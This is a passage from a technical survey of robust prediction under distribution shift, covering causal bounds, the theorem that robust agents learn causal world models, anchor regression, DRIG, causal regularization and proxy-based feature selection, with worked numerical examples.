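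When Y has noise, the last two terms no longer vanish. With absolute error in the running example, the parents-only predictor has an average loss of 0.80 both before and after the decoupling intervention, so the two terms sum to 1.60. The all-features predictor has a loss of 0.56 before and 1.13 after, for a sum of 1.69, because its advantage in training is smaller than its disadvantage afterwards. Tople and colleagues argue that an environment where this happens always exists, and that the largest value of the bound over all new environments is therefore no larger for parents-only models than for all-features models.

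A model with a smaller upper bound can still have a higher loss. The bounds also limit only the increase in loss, which can be small for a model that was poor from the start. If only X₁ shifts in the running example, neither predictor's loss increases, and the all-features predictor remains more accurate. The bound can also be very loose. With unlimited training data and no change of environment, the loss does not increase, yet the bound for the parents-only predictor is still 1.60.

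Tople and colleagues also list the L2 loss among those that obey the triangle inequality. They give the conditional mean as the best predictor for this loss, so they must mean squared error, which violates the inequality. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

For parents-only models, a different argument gives a valid and tighter bound. The difference Y − m averages zero at every value of the parents, so under squared error

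L_P(h, Y) = L_P(h, m) + L_P(m, Y),

and the same equation holds under P*. Subtracting one from the other gives

L_{P*}(h, Y) − L_P(h, Y) ≤ disc(P, P*) + L_{P*}(m, Y) − L_P(m, Y).

The two noise terms now have opposite signs. They cancel in the running example, where the noise is the same everywhere. In the income example their difference is 61.6 − 13.6 = 48, the increase that would remain even with a perfect estimate of m.

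### The worst case of a particular rule

Someone who already has a causal model can calculate a worst case directly instead of relying on a general bound. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) presents a method for doing this when the variables take a limited number of values. The user chooses which mechanisms may change and specifies an event, such as a false positive. Finding exactly how likely the event can become often takes too much computation, so the method combines the causal model and the decision rule in a single computation that returns guaranteed upper and lower limits on that probability.

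In the skin example, 60% of people who get a lot of sun have skin damage, and 10% of the others do. A rule that predicts damage whenever vitamin D is high is initially wrong for 35% of the population. If the mechanism for vitamin D can change in any way that still depends only on sunlight, the worst case is that everyone who gets a lot of sun has low vitamin D and everyone else has high vitamin D. The rule is then wrong for 60% of the half who get a lot of sun and 90% of the other half, or 75% of the population.

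Wang and colleagues call such a change of probabilities a parametric intervention. They also allow structural interventions, which change the arrows of the graph. If skin damage affected vitamin D so that exactly the people with damage had low levels, the rule would be wrong for everyone. A rule based on sunlight is wrong for 25% of people in all of these cases. The limits are only as reliable as the causal model and the list of possible changes, so a change that the user left out could produce a larger error.

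### The converse: low regret requires a causal model

In exchange for its guarantee, a parents-only predictor performs worse than it could in environments where the other inputs still help predict Y. A decision rule's regret is the gap between its performance and the best possible performance in the same environment. In the running example, an agent that knew what had changed could avoid this regret by using both inputs while X₂ still responded to Y, and X₁ alone once somebody had replaced X₂.

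Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under enough different changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Prediction is a special case in which the decision is the guess and the utility is the negative of the loss. After a change, the agent is told what changed but is not retrained.

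The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on other variables. For example, an intervention might set the variable to a constant, add 2 to it, or swap yes and no. A mixture applies several such interventions, each with a certain probability. The agent's regret must be at most δ under every mixture of local interventions on the environment, including those on variables the agent cannot observe.

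The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect any of the environment variables that influence the utility.
- The best decision rule is not the same for every distribution of the environment variables.

It also leaves out a negligible set of finely balanced environments. For instance, a variable might affect the variance of the utility but not its average. No decision would then depend on that variable, so the agent's behaviour could not reveal the variable's role.

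Under these conditions, the agent's decision rules determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. The reconstruction is exact if the regret is zero. For small δ, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decision rules with low regret.

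The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision switches. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of illness is above 20%, and has to decide without seeing them. We tell the doctor that a cure has reached a fraction q of the patients. If the original rate of illness was p, it is now (1 − q)p. If the doctor stops treating at q = 0.5, then p must be 0.4.

Next we tell the doctor that everyone has been made to smoke. If the doctor now stops treating only at q = 0.75, the rate of illness when everyone smokes must be 0.8, so smoking causes the illness. If we instead say that everyone has taken a drug that makes them cough, the doctor still stops treating at q = 0.5, because coughing does not cause the illness. Both smoking and coughing may correlate with illness in the doctor's past data, but a doctor who treated the two announcements alike would make serious mistakes.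 A doctor with a small regret might switch slightly too early or too late, so we would recover p only approximately.

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the general case by induction. To keep utility high under many disturbances, the agent has to know how utility depends on its direct causes, how those depend on their own causes, and so on back through the graph.

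The theorem also limits what any learning method can achieve. Richens and Everitt consider a label that causes a feature, and a learner that knows their joint distribution perfectly. That distribution does not in general reveal the direction of causation, but the right response to an intervention on the feature depends on that direction. Without further assumptions or data, therefore, no method can have low regret under both covariate shift and label shift. Unlabelled cases from the new environments can help in principle, because an intervention on the label changes the distribution of the feature only if the label causes the feature.

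"Learned a causal model" here means that an outsider who could observe the agent's decisions under all these interventions could work out the model from them. The agent need not store the model in a recognisable form. Low regret under all these interventions is a much stronger requirement than good performance in a few new hospitals. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. The parents-only predictor can have a low worst-case risk without having low regret in every environment, so it is not a counterexample.

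*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) relaxes several of the assumptions. It extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as an industrial robot that moves around and handles tools, and to sequences of decisions by agents that see only part of their surroundings.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. It proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals in one fully observed environment must have learned to predict how that environment responds to its actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to those conditions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the limit on worst-case regret with one on average regret.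 The recovered model predicts what happens after each action, but in general it does not identify causal relations between parts of the environment at the same moment. An agent with only one-step goals does not need an accurate model.

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent is told what has changed, but a deployed predictor rarely is. They point out that their conclusion still applies to an agent that achieves the same low regret without being told, since its task is harder. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that has to infer its environment from experience. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, and any nearly optimal agent is likely to reach that state, then the agent's memory at that point must differ between the two environments.

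Total variation distance measures this difference, and is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance is at least about 0.8 if the agent is certain to reach the state, a wrong action there reduces the agent's total reward by 10, its total shortfall is at most 1, and future rewards count almost as much as present ones. Recovering a model of how the environment responds to actions requires the further assumption that the memory also holds enough information to estimate the value of actions for a rich set of additional goals. A predictor that handles each case separately has no such memory, so it cannot learn that X₂ has stopped responding to Y unless it is given information about the change.

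## Shifts of limited size, where non-causal features still pay

The parents-only predictor is minimax optimal when the other inputs may change without limit, but many real changes are smaller. A laboratory may switch to an instrument that reads slightly higher, or a hospital may order a test somewhat more often. After such a change, an effect feature still carries information about the target. A predictor that leaves it out is less accurate, in exchange for protection against larger shifts that may never happen.

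### A bounded shift in the running example

In the running example, Y = X₁ + e₁ and X₂ = Y + e₂. Suppose a new instrument adds a constant c to every reading of X₂, so that X₂ = Y + e₂ + c. Setting X₂ to a constant would cut its link to Y, but this shift leaves the link in place. The error of the all-features predictor is now

Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = (e₁ − e₂ − c)/2,

with a mean square of 0.5 + c²/4. The parents-only error is still 1, so the all-features predictor is worse only if c is larger than about 1.41 in either direction. For comparison, the noise in X₂ has a standard deviation of 1.

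Now suppose we know only that |c| is at most C. Consider the predictor (1 − b)X₁ + bX₂. The two weights add up to 1 because the error would otherwise contain a leftover multiple of X₁. The error is (1 − b)e₁ − be₂ − bc, and its largest mean square is

(1 − b)² + b²(1 + C²).

This is smallest at b = 1/(2 + C²), where it equals (1 + C²)/(2 + C²).

| Largest shift C | Best weight on X₂ | Worst-case risk | Risk if no shift occurs | Worst-case risk, all-features | Worst-case risk, parents-only |
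|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 6.75 | 1 |

For every finite C, the best predictor gives X₂ some weight and has a lower worst-case risk than the parents-only predictor. The advantage is 1/(2 + C²), which is large for small shifts but falls to about 4% at C = 5. The parents-only predictor is then almost as good, and using it doesn't require knowing C.

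The bounded-shift predictor is still no worse than the parents-only one if C is moderately underestimated. Its error exceeds 1, the parents-only error, only when |c| exceeds √(2 + 2C²), which is about 3.16 for C = 2. However, the guarantee covers only shifts added to X₂. If an independent draw from the old distribution replaces X₂, the predictor for C = 2 has an error of 1.11, slightly above that of the parents-only predictor.

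### Anchor regression

With many inputs, a single number C is not enough, because some combinations of inputs may shift much more than others. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) estimates the likely shifts from differences already in the training data. An anchor is a variable that records these differences, such as the hospital, the year or the experimental batch. It may affect any of the inputs, the target and the hidden variables, but they must not affect it. The anchor is needed only during training.

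Let r = Y − bᵀX be the error of a linear predictor with weights b, and let P_A r be the part of this error that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. If the anchor is the hospital and all variables have mean zero overall, P_A r is the average error in each hospital. Anchor regression minimises

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²].

The first term measures errors within hospitals, and the second, weighted by γ, measures how far the hospitals' average errors lie from zero. To fit the model, we can multiply the part of every variable that the anchor explains by √γ, which exaggerates the differences between hospitals, and then run ordinary least squares.

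The main theorem says that for every b, the penalised objective equals a worst-case risk:

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²] = sup_{v ∈ 𝒱_γ} E_v[(Y − bᵀX)²].

Here v lists the amounts by which a new environment shifts each variable, and those shifts then pass along the arrows of the graph. The set 𝒱_γ contains every v with

vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ,

where the matrix M describes how strongly the anchor A moves each variable. The sign ⪯ means that in every direction, that is, for every weighted combination of the variables, the squared shift is at most γ times its mean square in training. Because the theorem is an equality, minimising the objective gives the linear predictor with the smallest worst-case risk over this set.

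The theorem assumes a linear structural causal model in which the anchor only adds to the variables and the noise keeps its distribution. The graph can contain loops. The theorem also covers shifts in the target and in hidden variables, provided the anchor moved them in training, so the target's mechanism doesn't have to stay fixed.

Suppose the running example has two equally large training hospitals, one whose instrument reads X₂ too high by 1 and one whose instrument reads it too low by 1. The average errors are then −b and b, and the objective is

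(1 − b)² + b² + γb².

This is the earlier worst-case risk with C² = γ, so the four rows of the table are the solutions for γ = 0, 1, 4 and 25. Three values of γ correspond to familiar methods:

- At γ = 0, the method ignores differences between hospitals and learns only from variation within them. Statisticians call this partialling out the anchor. The weight on X₂ is 1/2.
- At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the result is least squares on the pooled data. The weight is 1/3, because pooling two differently calibrated instruments already makes X₂ look less reliable.
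- As γ goes to infinity, the method first makes the average errors as equal as it can and only then minimises the rest. This is instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects. It recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the target only through the inputs, is unrelated to the hidden confounders, and moves the inputs in enough directions. In the running example the weight on X₂ falls to zero.

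A non-causal association can also be useful when the only input is a cause. In an example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a hidden variable H affects both the input and the target:

X = A + H + e_X, Y = X + 2H + e_Y,

where A is 1 or −1 and the other terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1. But a high X also suggests a high H, so a larger coefficient predicts better in training. The table gives the mean squared errors that follow from these equations when a new environment replaces A by a fixed shift t.

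| Fit | Coefficient of X | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| γ = ∞ (causal) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5, the predictor is minimax optimal for shifts up to √5, or about 2.24, and it beats the causal coefficient until the shift reaches about 3.46. In a second example, where the shift affects H instead of X, the causal coefficient does worse than the other three fits at every shift size, because it is stable only under changes to the input.

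### Shifts in variance as well as in mean

Anchor regression accounts only for differences in averages. Suppose the two hospitals' instruments agree on average, but the second hospital's instrument adds noise of variance 2 to X₂. The average error is zero in both hospitals, so the penalty is zero. Anchor regression then returns the least-squares weight of 1/3 for any γ, even though X₂ is clearly less reliable in the second hospital's data.

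Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, address this with a method called DRIG, short for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. It compares the whole mean squared error between environments instead of only the average error. Let R_e(b) be the risk in environment e, and let environment 0 be a reference in which the variables are least disturbed. DRIG minimises

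R₀(b) + γ Σ_e ω_e (R_e(b) − R₀(b)),

where the weights ω_e add up to 1. At γ = 0 it fits the reference environment alone, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. For the two hospitals with equal weights, the difference in risk is 2b², so the objective is (1 − b)² + b² + γb². This is the same formula as before, and a larger γ again lowers the weight on X₂.

The corresponding theorem concerns the noise terms v of a new environment, which now include any disturbance. Let S_e be the matrix of average products of the noise terms in environment e. DRIG has the smallest worst-case risk of any linear predictor over all environments with

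E[vvᵀ] ⪯ S₀ + γ Σ_e ω_e (S_e − S₀).

A new environment may therefore differ from the reference by up to γ times the average training difference, in means, variances or both. DRIG and anchor regression are equivalent if the training environments differ only in their means and the reference has no shift. With two environments, anchor regression can protect against shifts in at most two directions, while DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if the second environment disturbs all the variables.

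Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on public data from human retinal cells in which gene editing had disturbed one gene at a time. They predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The training data held 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten sets of 100 to 500 cells, each with a disturbance to one of these ten genes. In the test environments, the disturbed gene was outside the ten. From several hundred such environments, they selected the 50 in which least squares fitted to the undisturbed cells predicted worst. Across these 50, DRIG's largest error fell as γ rose and levelled off above roughly γ = 5. Anchor regression improved in the same way but generally did less well. Because the environments were selected for poor predictions by least squares, the comparison favours the other methods. The results therefore show how much DRIG can help after a damaging shift, but they don't measure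 how often it helps.

They also predicted the heart rates of intensive-care patients, training on 784 cases from four regions of the United States and testing on 67 from a Boston hospital. DRIG outperformed pooled least squares, but anchor regression did not. Such a small test at one hospital is weak evidence for ranking the methods.

### Causal regularization with two environments

DRIG's theory assumes a reference environment that is less disturbed than the others in every direction, although Shen and colleagues show that a somewhat weaker condition is enough. Two hospitals may not provide such an environment, because X₁ may vary more at the first and X₂ more at the second. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption and the assumption that the causal model is linear.

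Their method relies on the fact that the mean squared error of a linear predictor depends on the environment only through the average squares and products of the inputs and the target. Collect these averages in a matrix M_e. The risk of a predictor with weights β is then

R_e(β) = [β, −1] M_e [β, −1]ᵀ.

Let R₊ be the sum of the risks in the two training environments and R_Δ their difference. R_Δ may be positive for some predictors and negative for others, so it cannot serve directly as a penalty. Berarducci and colleagues find the weights β* at which R_Δ is stationary, meaning that its slope is zero in every direction. They then turn every downward curve of R_Δ around that point into an upward one. Formally, if G_Δ is the difference between the two matrices of average input products, they replace its negative eigenvalues by their absolute values to get G_Δ⁺, and define

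R_Δ⁺(β) = (β − β*)ᵀ G_Δ⁺ (β − β*).

This penalty is never negative and is zero at β*. If M₊ is the sum of the two training matrices and M_Δ⁺ is the matrix that corresponds to R_Δ⁺, the set of possible test environments is

M_e ⪯ ½M₊ + (γ/2)M_Δ⁺,

and the worst-case risk over this set is

½R₊(β) + (γ/2)R_Δ⁺(β).

Multiplying both sides of the matrix inequality by [β, −1] shows that no environment in the set has a risk above the bound. The bound is tight because the set includes a normal distribution whose averages equal the right-hand side of the inequality, and its risk equals the bound. The proof does not involve causes and mainly requires the averages to be finite. The predictor must be linear in its coefficients, but its inputs may include nonlinear functions of the original variables.

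Here γ = 0 gives pooled least squares, whereas in anchor regression and DRIG γ = 1 does. For the two hospitals with different noise in X₂, the objective is (1 − b)² + (2 + γ)b², so the solution at γ is the same as DRIG's at γ + 1.

Causal regularization has an advantage over anchor regression when the environments disturb different inputs. In the running example, suppose one hospital raises X₁ by 3 on average and the other raises X₂ by 1. With weights a and b, equal average errors require 3a + 2b = 3. The causal weights a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy this equation, but so do a = 1/3 and b = 1. In a simulation with the same causal chain, Berarducci and colleagues found that causal regularization approached the causal weights as γ grew, while anchor regression converged to different weights.

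The limit β* equals the causal coefficients only under extra conditions. The average of the target given its causes must be linear in those causes and the same in every environment. The average product of each input with the remaining error must also be the same across environments, and the environments must differ in every direction of the inputs. In another simulation, the second environment shifted the target itself, and a hidden variable confounded one of the inputs. The limit was (0.44, −0.92), while the causal coefficients were (1, 0). The second input was an effect of the target, so it contained information about the shift that the cause could not provide.

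Berarducci and colleagues applied causal regularization to the same retinal-cell data as Shen and colleagues, but tested it on all 417 remaining environments. They trained on 11,485 undisturbed cells and 1,120 cells with a disturbance to one of four input genes. Pooled least squares had lower error than causal regularization in 75.3% of the test environments. Most differences were small, but causal regularization had larger gains in a minority of cases. When they used only 100 cells from each training environment, least squares had the lower error in only 95 of the 417 test environments (22.8%).

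They attribute the first result to the many test environments that resembled the pooled training data, and the second to the instability of least squares in small samples. If so, much of the gain with 100 cells may come from more stable estimates rather than from protection against shifts. A comparison with an ordinary penalty on large weights would help separate the two. Also, by their approximate classification in the full-sample analysis, fewer than half of the test environments (198 of 417) belonged to the set over which the chosen predictor is guaranteed to be minimax optimal.

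Their other experiment used a light tunnel, a physical device with lamps, polarizers and sensors whose causal graph is known. The target was the infrared reading of one sensor, which has five direct causes among 17 inputs. The 53 environments form 1,378 pairs, and each pair served as a training set. The method chose a γ above zero in 857 pairs. On average over these pairs, it correctly left out 68.1% of the non-causes and found 63.7% of the causes, while least squares left out 64.1% and found 64.7%. The difference for causes was not statistically significant. The p-value for non-causes was very small, but it is hard to interpret because the pairs share environments and so are not independent.

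This experiment measured how well the methods identify causes, not how well they predict after a shift. It was also an easy case for least squares, since the graph contains no effects of the target that could mislead a predictor.

### A large test in intensive care

In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) applied anchor regression to data on 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China, which they describe as the method's largest application to date. The models predicted circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and future blood levels of lactate and creatinine. They used the database as the anchor, and tested both the linear method and a version built from decision trees, for which no comparable guarantee exists.

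In intensive care, the use of vasopressors is a feature with both a causal and a non-causal association. These drugs raise blood pressure, an effect that should be similar everywhere. Doctors give them to very sick patients, so they are also associated with higher mortality, but the strength of this association depends on each hospital's treatment policy.

The study trained on six databases, holding each out in turn as the unseen test case. It used the other three only for testing because their patients or records differed most. For creatinine, the tree-based method with γ above 1 reduced the mean squared error by about 1% in four of the unseen databases and by about 3% in a Chinese children's hospital. The linear method reduced the error by about 1% to 3% in three databases. For kidney injury, the children's hospital again had the largest improvement, about 4% on a measure of how well the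 model detects rare events.

Londschien and colleagues also calculated how many local patients a model trained only on local data would need to match each transferred model. In several databases, using the best γ roughly doubled that number. In the children's hospital, however, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the transferred creatinine models, even with the best γ. Such an unusual hospital would benefit more from collecting a little of its own data than from searching for a better γ.

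The gains varied across tasks and databases, and they show what a suitable γ could achieve, which a developer might not have picked. The study supports a partial penalty on unstable associations, but it did not include a parents-only predictor, so it does not show how a model restricted to causes would have performed.

### Choosing γ

In theory, γ is the squared ratio of the largest expected shift to the typical training shift, so if we expect shifts up to twice the typical size, γ should be 4 on the scale of anchor regression. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also give a probabilistic rule for choosing γ. If the inputs, the target and a single continuous anchor are jointly normal, the mean squared error varies with the anchor's value, and a suitable γ minimises a chosen quantile of that error. For the 95% quantile, γ is about 3.84.

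In the running example, if we prepare for C = 2 and the shift is only 1, the error is 0.75 instead of the 0.67 that the right choice guarantees. If we prepare for C = 1 and the shift is 2, the error is 1 instead of 0.83. Setting γ somewhat too large is therefore safer here than setting it too small, but preparing for C = 5 when no shift occurs nearly doubles the error, from 0.50 to 0.93.

In some datasets, the choice of γ doesn't affect the fit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if the fits for γ = 0 and γ = ∞ agree, all the fits in between agree too. They call this anchor stability and show that, under further assumptions, the shared coefficients are causal effects.

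Otherwise developers can try to learn γ from data, for instance by leaving out one training environment at a time and choosing the value that gives the best predictions for the omitted environments. In the intensive-care study this usually gave a γ between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider reasonable for hospitals like those in the training data but too small for the three unusual databases. Omitting a familiar hospital can't show how much an unfamiliar one will differ from the rest. Londschien and colleagues also considered judging each γ by the omitted environment with the largest error, but some hospitals' patients are harder to predict under any model, so the largest error may not come from the largest shift.

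They also found that the best γ depends on the strength of the ordinary penalties that keep a model's weights small. In the linear models, making such a penalty ten times as strong lowered the best γ by a factor of about ten, so γ is hard to set from knowledge of the shift alone.

Berarducci and colleagues choose the γ with the smallest R_Δ⁺ on held-out data. This criterion measures distance from the limiting solution β*, not overall accuracy. With unlimited data it would always select the largest γ, and in two of their simulations it did select the largest value tested. This may be one reason their method did worse than least squares in most environments of the full retinal-cell data.

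A few cases from the new environment can help more than any of these rules. Shen and colleagues choose γ and the environment weights so that the averages DRIG is designed for match those in the new data. Unlabelled inputs are enough for most of this calibration. In the retinal-cell data, the versions calibrated with a small number of labelled cells outperformed every method that used only the training data.

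### Shifts in directions never seen in training

A large γ magnifies the differences between the training environments, but it cannot add new ones. Suppose the training hospitals in the running example differ only in the average of X₁. The all-features predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2 has the same average error in all of them, so its anchor regression penalty is zero. The method therefore returns this predictor for every γ, including infinity. If a later hospital shifts X₂ by c, the mean squared error rises by c²/4, as it would have without the penalty.

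Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, calculate how much protection is possible in such cases. They assume a linear model with hidden confounding, in which the training data determine the causal coefficients only along the directions that shifted in training. Many causal models then fit the data equally well but imply different effects for a new kind of shift. Kostin and colleagues look for the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk across these models.

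Take a single unseen direction, let u be the mean square of the new shift, and let w be the predictor's weight in that direction. Suppose the true coefficient could lie anywhere between −K and K. In the worst case, the new shift adds

u(K + |w|)²

to the risk. With K = 1 and w = 0.5 this is 2.25u. With w = 0 it is u, which is the least that any method can achieve, so even the best possible risk grows in proportion to u. By contrast, when all shifts lie in familiar directions, the risk of the best predictor levels off as they grow.

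If the unseen shift is large enough, the best predictor gives no weight to the new direction, even though a cause of the target may lie there. A parents-only predictor would keep the cause, but we can't tell from the training data which inputs are the parents. When the unseen shift is small, giving the new direction some weight still helps, as in the table for the running example. Anchor regression is close to optimal when unseen shifts are very small, but its risk generally grows faster than necessary when they are large. If the new environment has only unseen shifts, anchor regression's risk grows at the same rate as that of least squares.

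Kostin and colleagues tested this on single-cell data by predicting each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. They trained on undisturbed cells and cells with one of those three genes knocked out. When the test cells had the same knockout, anchor regression and DRIG did best. As the share of test cells with other knockouts rose, both methods fell further behind the predictor designed for unseen directions.

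## Missing and confounded causes

A predictor that uses only the target's recorded causes can fail if the data leave out another cause, even when the target's mechanism stays the same. The distribution of the missing cause may change between environments, and a non-causal feature may then be a useful substitute for that cause. If the missing cause also affects the recorded causes, predicting the target from them is no longer the same as estimating their effect on it.

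### An unobserved parent

Split the parents of Y into the observed ones, C, and the unobserved ones, U. Zuo and Wang write the distribution of Y given the observed parents in environment e as

P_e(y | c) = ∫ P(y | c, u) P_e(u | c) du.

The first factor under the integral is Y's mechanism, which is the same in every environment. The second is the distribution of the missing parents among cases with observed values c. If this distribution changes, P_e(y | c) changes too.

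In the skin example, suppose the data record sunlight but not genetic predisposition. Suppose also that, among people who get a lot of sun, 90% of those with the predisposition and 50% of those without it have skin damage. If a quarter of the people who get a lot of sun in one region have the predisposition, 60% of them will have damage. If half have it in another region, 70% will have damage. A predictor trained in the first region would underestimate the rate in the second, although sunlight and genes produce damage in the same way in both.

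An intervention on the observed cause can also change the second factor. If people with the predisposition burn easily and avoid the sun, they are rare among people who get a lot of sun. If everyone had to work outdoors, they would no longer be rare in that group, and the group's rate of damage would rise.

Hair colour might help in both cases if it correlates with the predisposition. It would then be a proxy, which is an observed non-causal feature that carries information about an unobserved cause of the target.

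### When a proxy helps

Zuo and Wang study proxies in a model with one observed parent, C₂, and one unobserved parent, C₁:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε_Y, X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X,

where C₁, C₂ and both noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. X is not an effect of Y, but both parents of Y affect it. On its own it is useless in the training data, because its covariance with Y is 1 − 1 = 0. Together with C₂ it becomes useful, since X + C₂ = C₁ + ε_X is a noisy measurement of the missing parent.

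Without X, the best predictor is C₂, with the error C₁ + ε_Y and a mean squared error of 2. With X, it is

C₂ + b(X + C₂),

where b is the weight on the proxy. The error is then (1 − b)C₁ + ε_Y − bε_X. In training its mean square is (1 − b)² + 1 + b², which is smallest at b = 1/2, where it equals 1.5.

In a new environment, let μ be the distance of C₁'s mean from its training mean and q the variance of ε_X. As long as C₁ still has variance 1, the proxy lowers the mean squared error by

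b(2 − b)(1 + μ²) − b²q.

The proxy therefore helps if q is below (2 − b)(1 + μ²)/b. For b = 1/2 and μ = 0, this threshold is 3. Since ε_X already has variance 1, the proxy hurts once the added noise has variance above 2.

The threshold depends on the training data. If the data come from several environments in which the variance of ε_X averages 3, least squares gives the proxy a weight of only 1/4, and the proxy then helps until q exceeds 7. More noise in the proxy during training leads to a smaller weight, so the proxy remains useful at higher noise levels later.

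The table gives the mean squared errors after various changes, for predictors trained on undisturbed data.

| Change | C₂ only | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Shifting the mean of C₁ by d | 2 + d² | 1.5 + d²/4 |
| Adding noise of variance w to C₂ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Adding noise of variance w to X | 2 | 1.5 + w/4 |
| Adding noise of variance w to C₁ | 2 + w | 1.5 + w/4 |
| Shifting the mean of X by d | 2 | 1.5 + d²/4 |

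When C₁ shifts, both predictors get worse, but the error of the parents-only predictor rises four times as fast. The proxy X follows the missing parent C₁, so including it corrects half of each deviation. Dropping X would therefore make the predictor less robust to this shift.

**Shifts in C₂.** Neither error changes. Both predictors have learned the correct effect of C₂, and C₂ cancels out of X + C₂.

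When X shifts, only the predictor that uses X as a proxy gets worse. The minimax argument is meant for this kind of shift. If the shift is large enough, the predictor that leaves out X does better.

If the training environments include shifts in C₁, methods that search for an invariant set find none. The average of Y is C₂ + μ given C₂ and (3C₂ + X + μ)/2 given both inputs, so both averages depend on the environment through μ. A method that falls back on the overall mean of Y does worse than the parents-only predictor in every environment.

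### Choosing features from unlabelled inputs

Developers often have inputs from a new environment before they know any outcomes. In this model, they can tell from the inputs whether the proxy has become noisier, because the variance of X minus the variance of C₂ equals 1 + q when C₁ has variance 1. Zuo and Wang use this kind of information in a method called environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS).

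EACS first fits one predictor for each candidate set of features, using the pooled data from all training environments. It then summarises the inputs of each training environment, for example by their variances and correlations, and measures how well every predictor does there. From these summaries and performance measurements, it learns a rule that maps a summary to a choice of predictor. In a new environment, it summarises a batch of unlabelled inputs and applies the rule, which can pick one predictor or average several. None of these steps requires knowing which features are causes.

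Users who know some of the causes can require EACS to keep them. This makes the rule easier to learn from few or noisy data, but it can make predictions worse even if the causal knowledge is correct. When a known cause correlates with an unobserved parent, its fitted coefficient partly reflects that parent and may be wrong after a shift.

With m training environments and n cases in each, Zuo and Wang prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the expected error of the learned rule exceeds that of the best rule considered by at most

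4r_m + 2B√(log(1/η)/(2m)) + 2a_n + ε.

Here B is the largest possible loss, r_m measures the flexibility of the rules and predictors, a_n is the error in estimating each predictor's risk from n cases, and ε reflects imperfect optimisation. For classes of limited flexibility, r_m shrinks as the number of environments grows, and a_n shrinks as the number of cases grows. The proof assumes that the training and test environments are independent draws from one population. This is the i.i.d. assumption applied to environments instead of individual cases, so the bound does not cover an entirely new kind of environment.

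In simulations with shifts in the mean of C₁ and noise on C₂ or X, EACS had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using both features and 3.38 for always using C₂ alone. EACS did worse than always keeping the proxy when it had few training environments and very noisy outcomes (2.80 against 2.49). When no training environment had disturbed the proxy, EACS could not learn when to drop it, and its error was the same as if it had always kept it.

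The main alternative is a contextual predictor, which lets every coefficient depend on the summary u of the environment:

a + βᵀW + γᵀu + WᵀBu,

where W stands for the observed inputs. It can lower the weight on a proxy gradually as the proxy gets noisier, whereas EACS can only choose among fixed predictors or average them. In the basic simulation it was more accurate than EACS, with an error of 1.81. But it has more to learn. After Zuo and Wang added eight irrelevant inputs, its error rose to 3.02, while that of EACS was 2.15. It also has to extrapolate when the new shifts are larger than those in training. Without any shifts in training its error was 3.45, compared with 2.42 for EACS.

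### Shifts that look the same

The simulations left out noise on C₁, the case in which the inputs are no help. Adding noise of variance w to either C₁ or X raises the variance of X to 3 + w, and leaves its covariance with C₂ at −1. Since all the variables are normal, the two environments have exactly the same distribution of inputs. With w = 4, the table gives these errors:

- If the noise is on C₁, using both features gives 2.5 and using C₂ alone gives 6.
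- If the noise is on X, using both features still gives 2.5, but using C₂ alone gives 2.

In the first environment, the extra variation in X comes from a cause of Y, which makes X more informative, but in the second it is unrelated to Y. No rule based on unlabelled inputs can make the right choice in both environments, however much data is available. The same problem arises when the mean of either C₁ or X may shift, and it affects the contextual predictor as much as it affects EACS.

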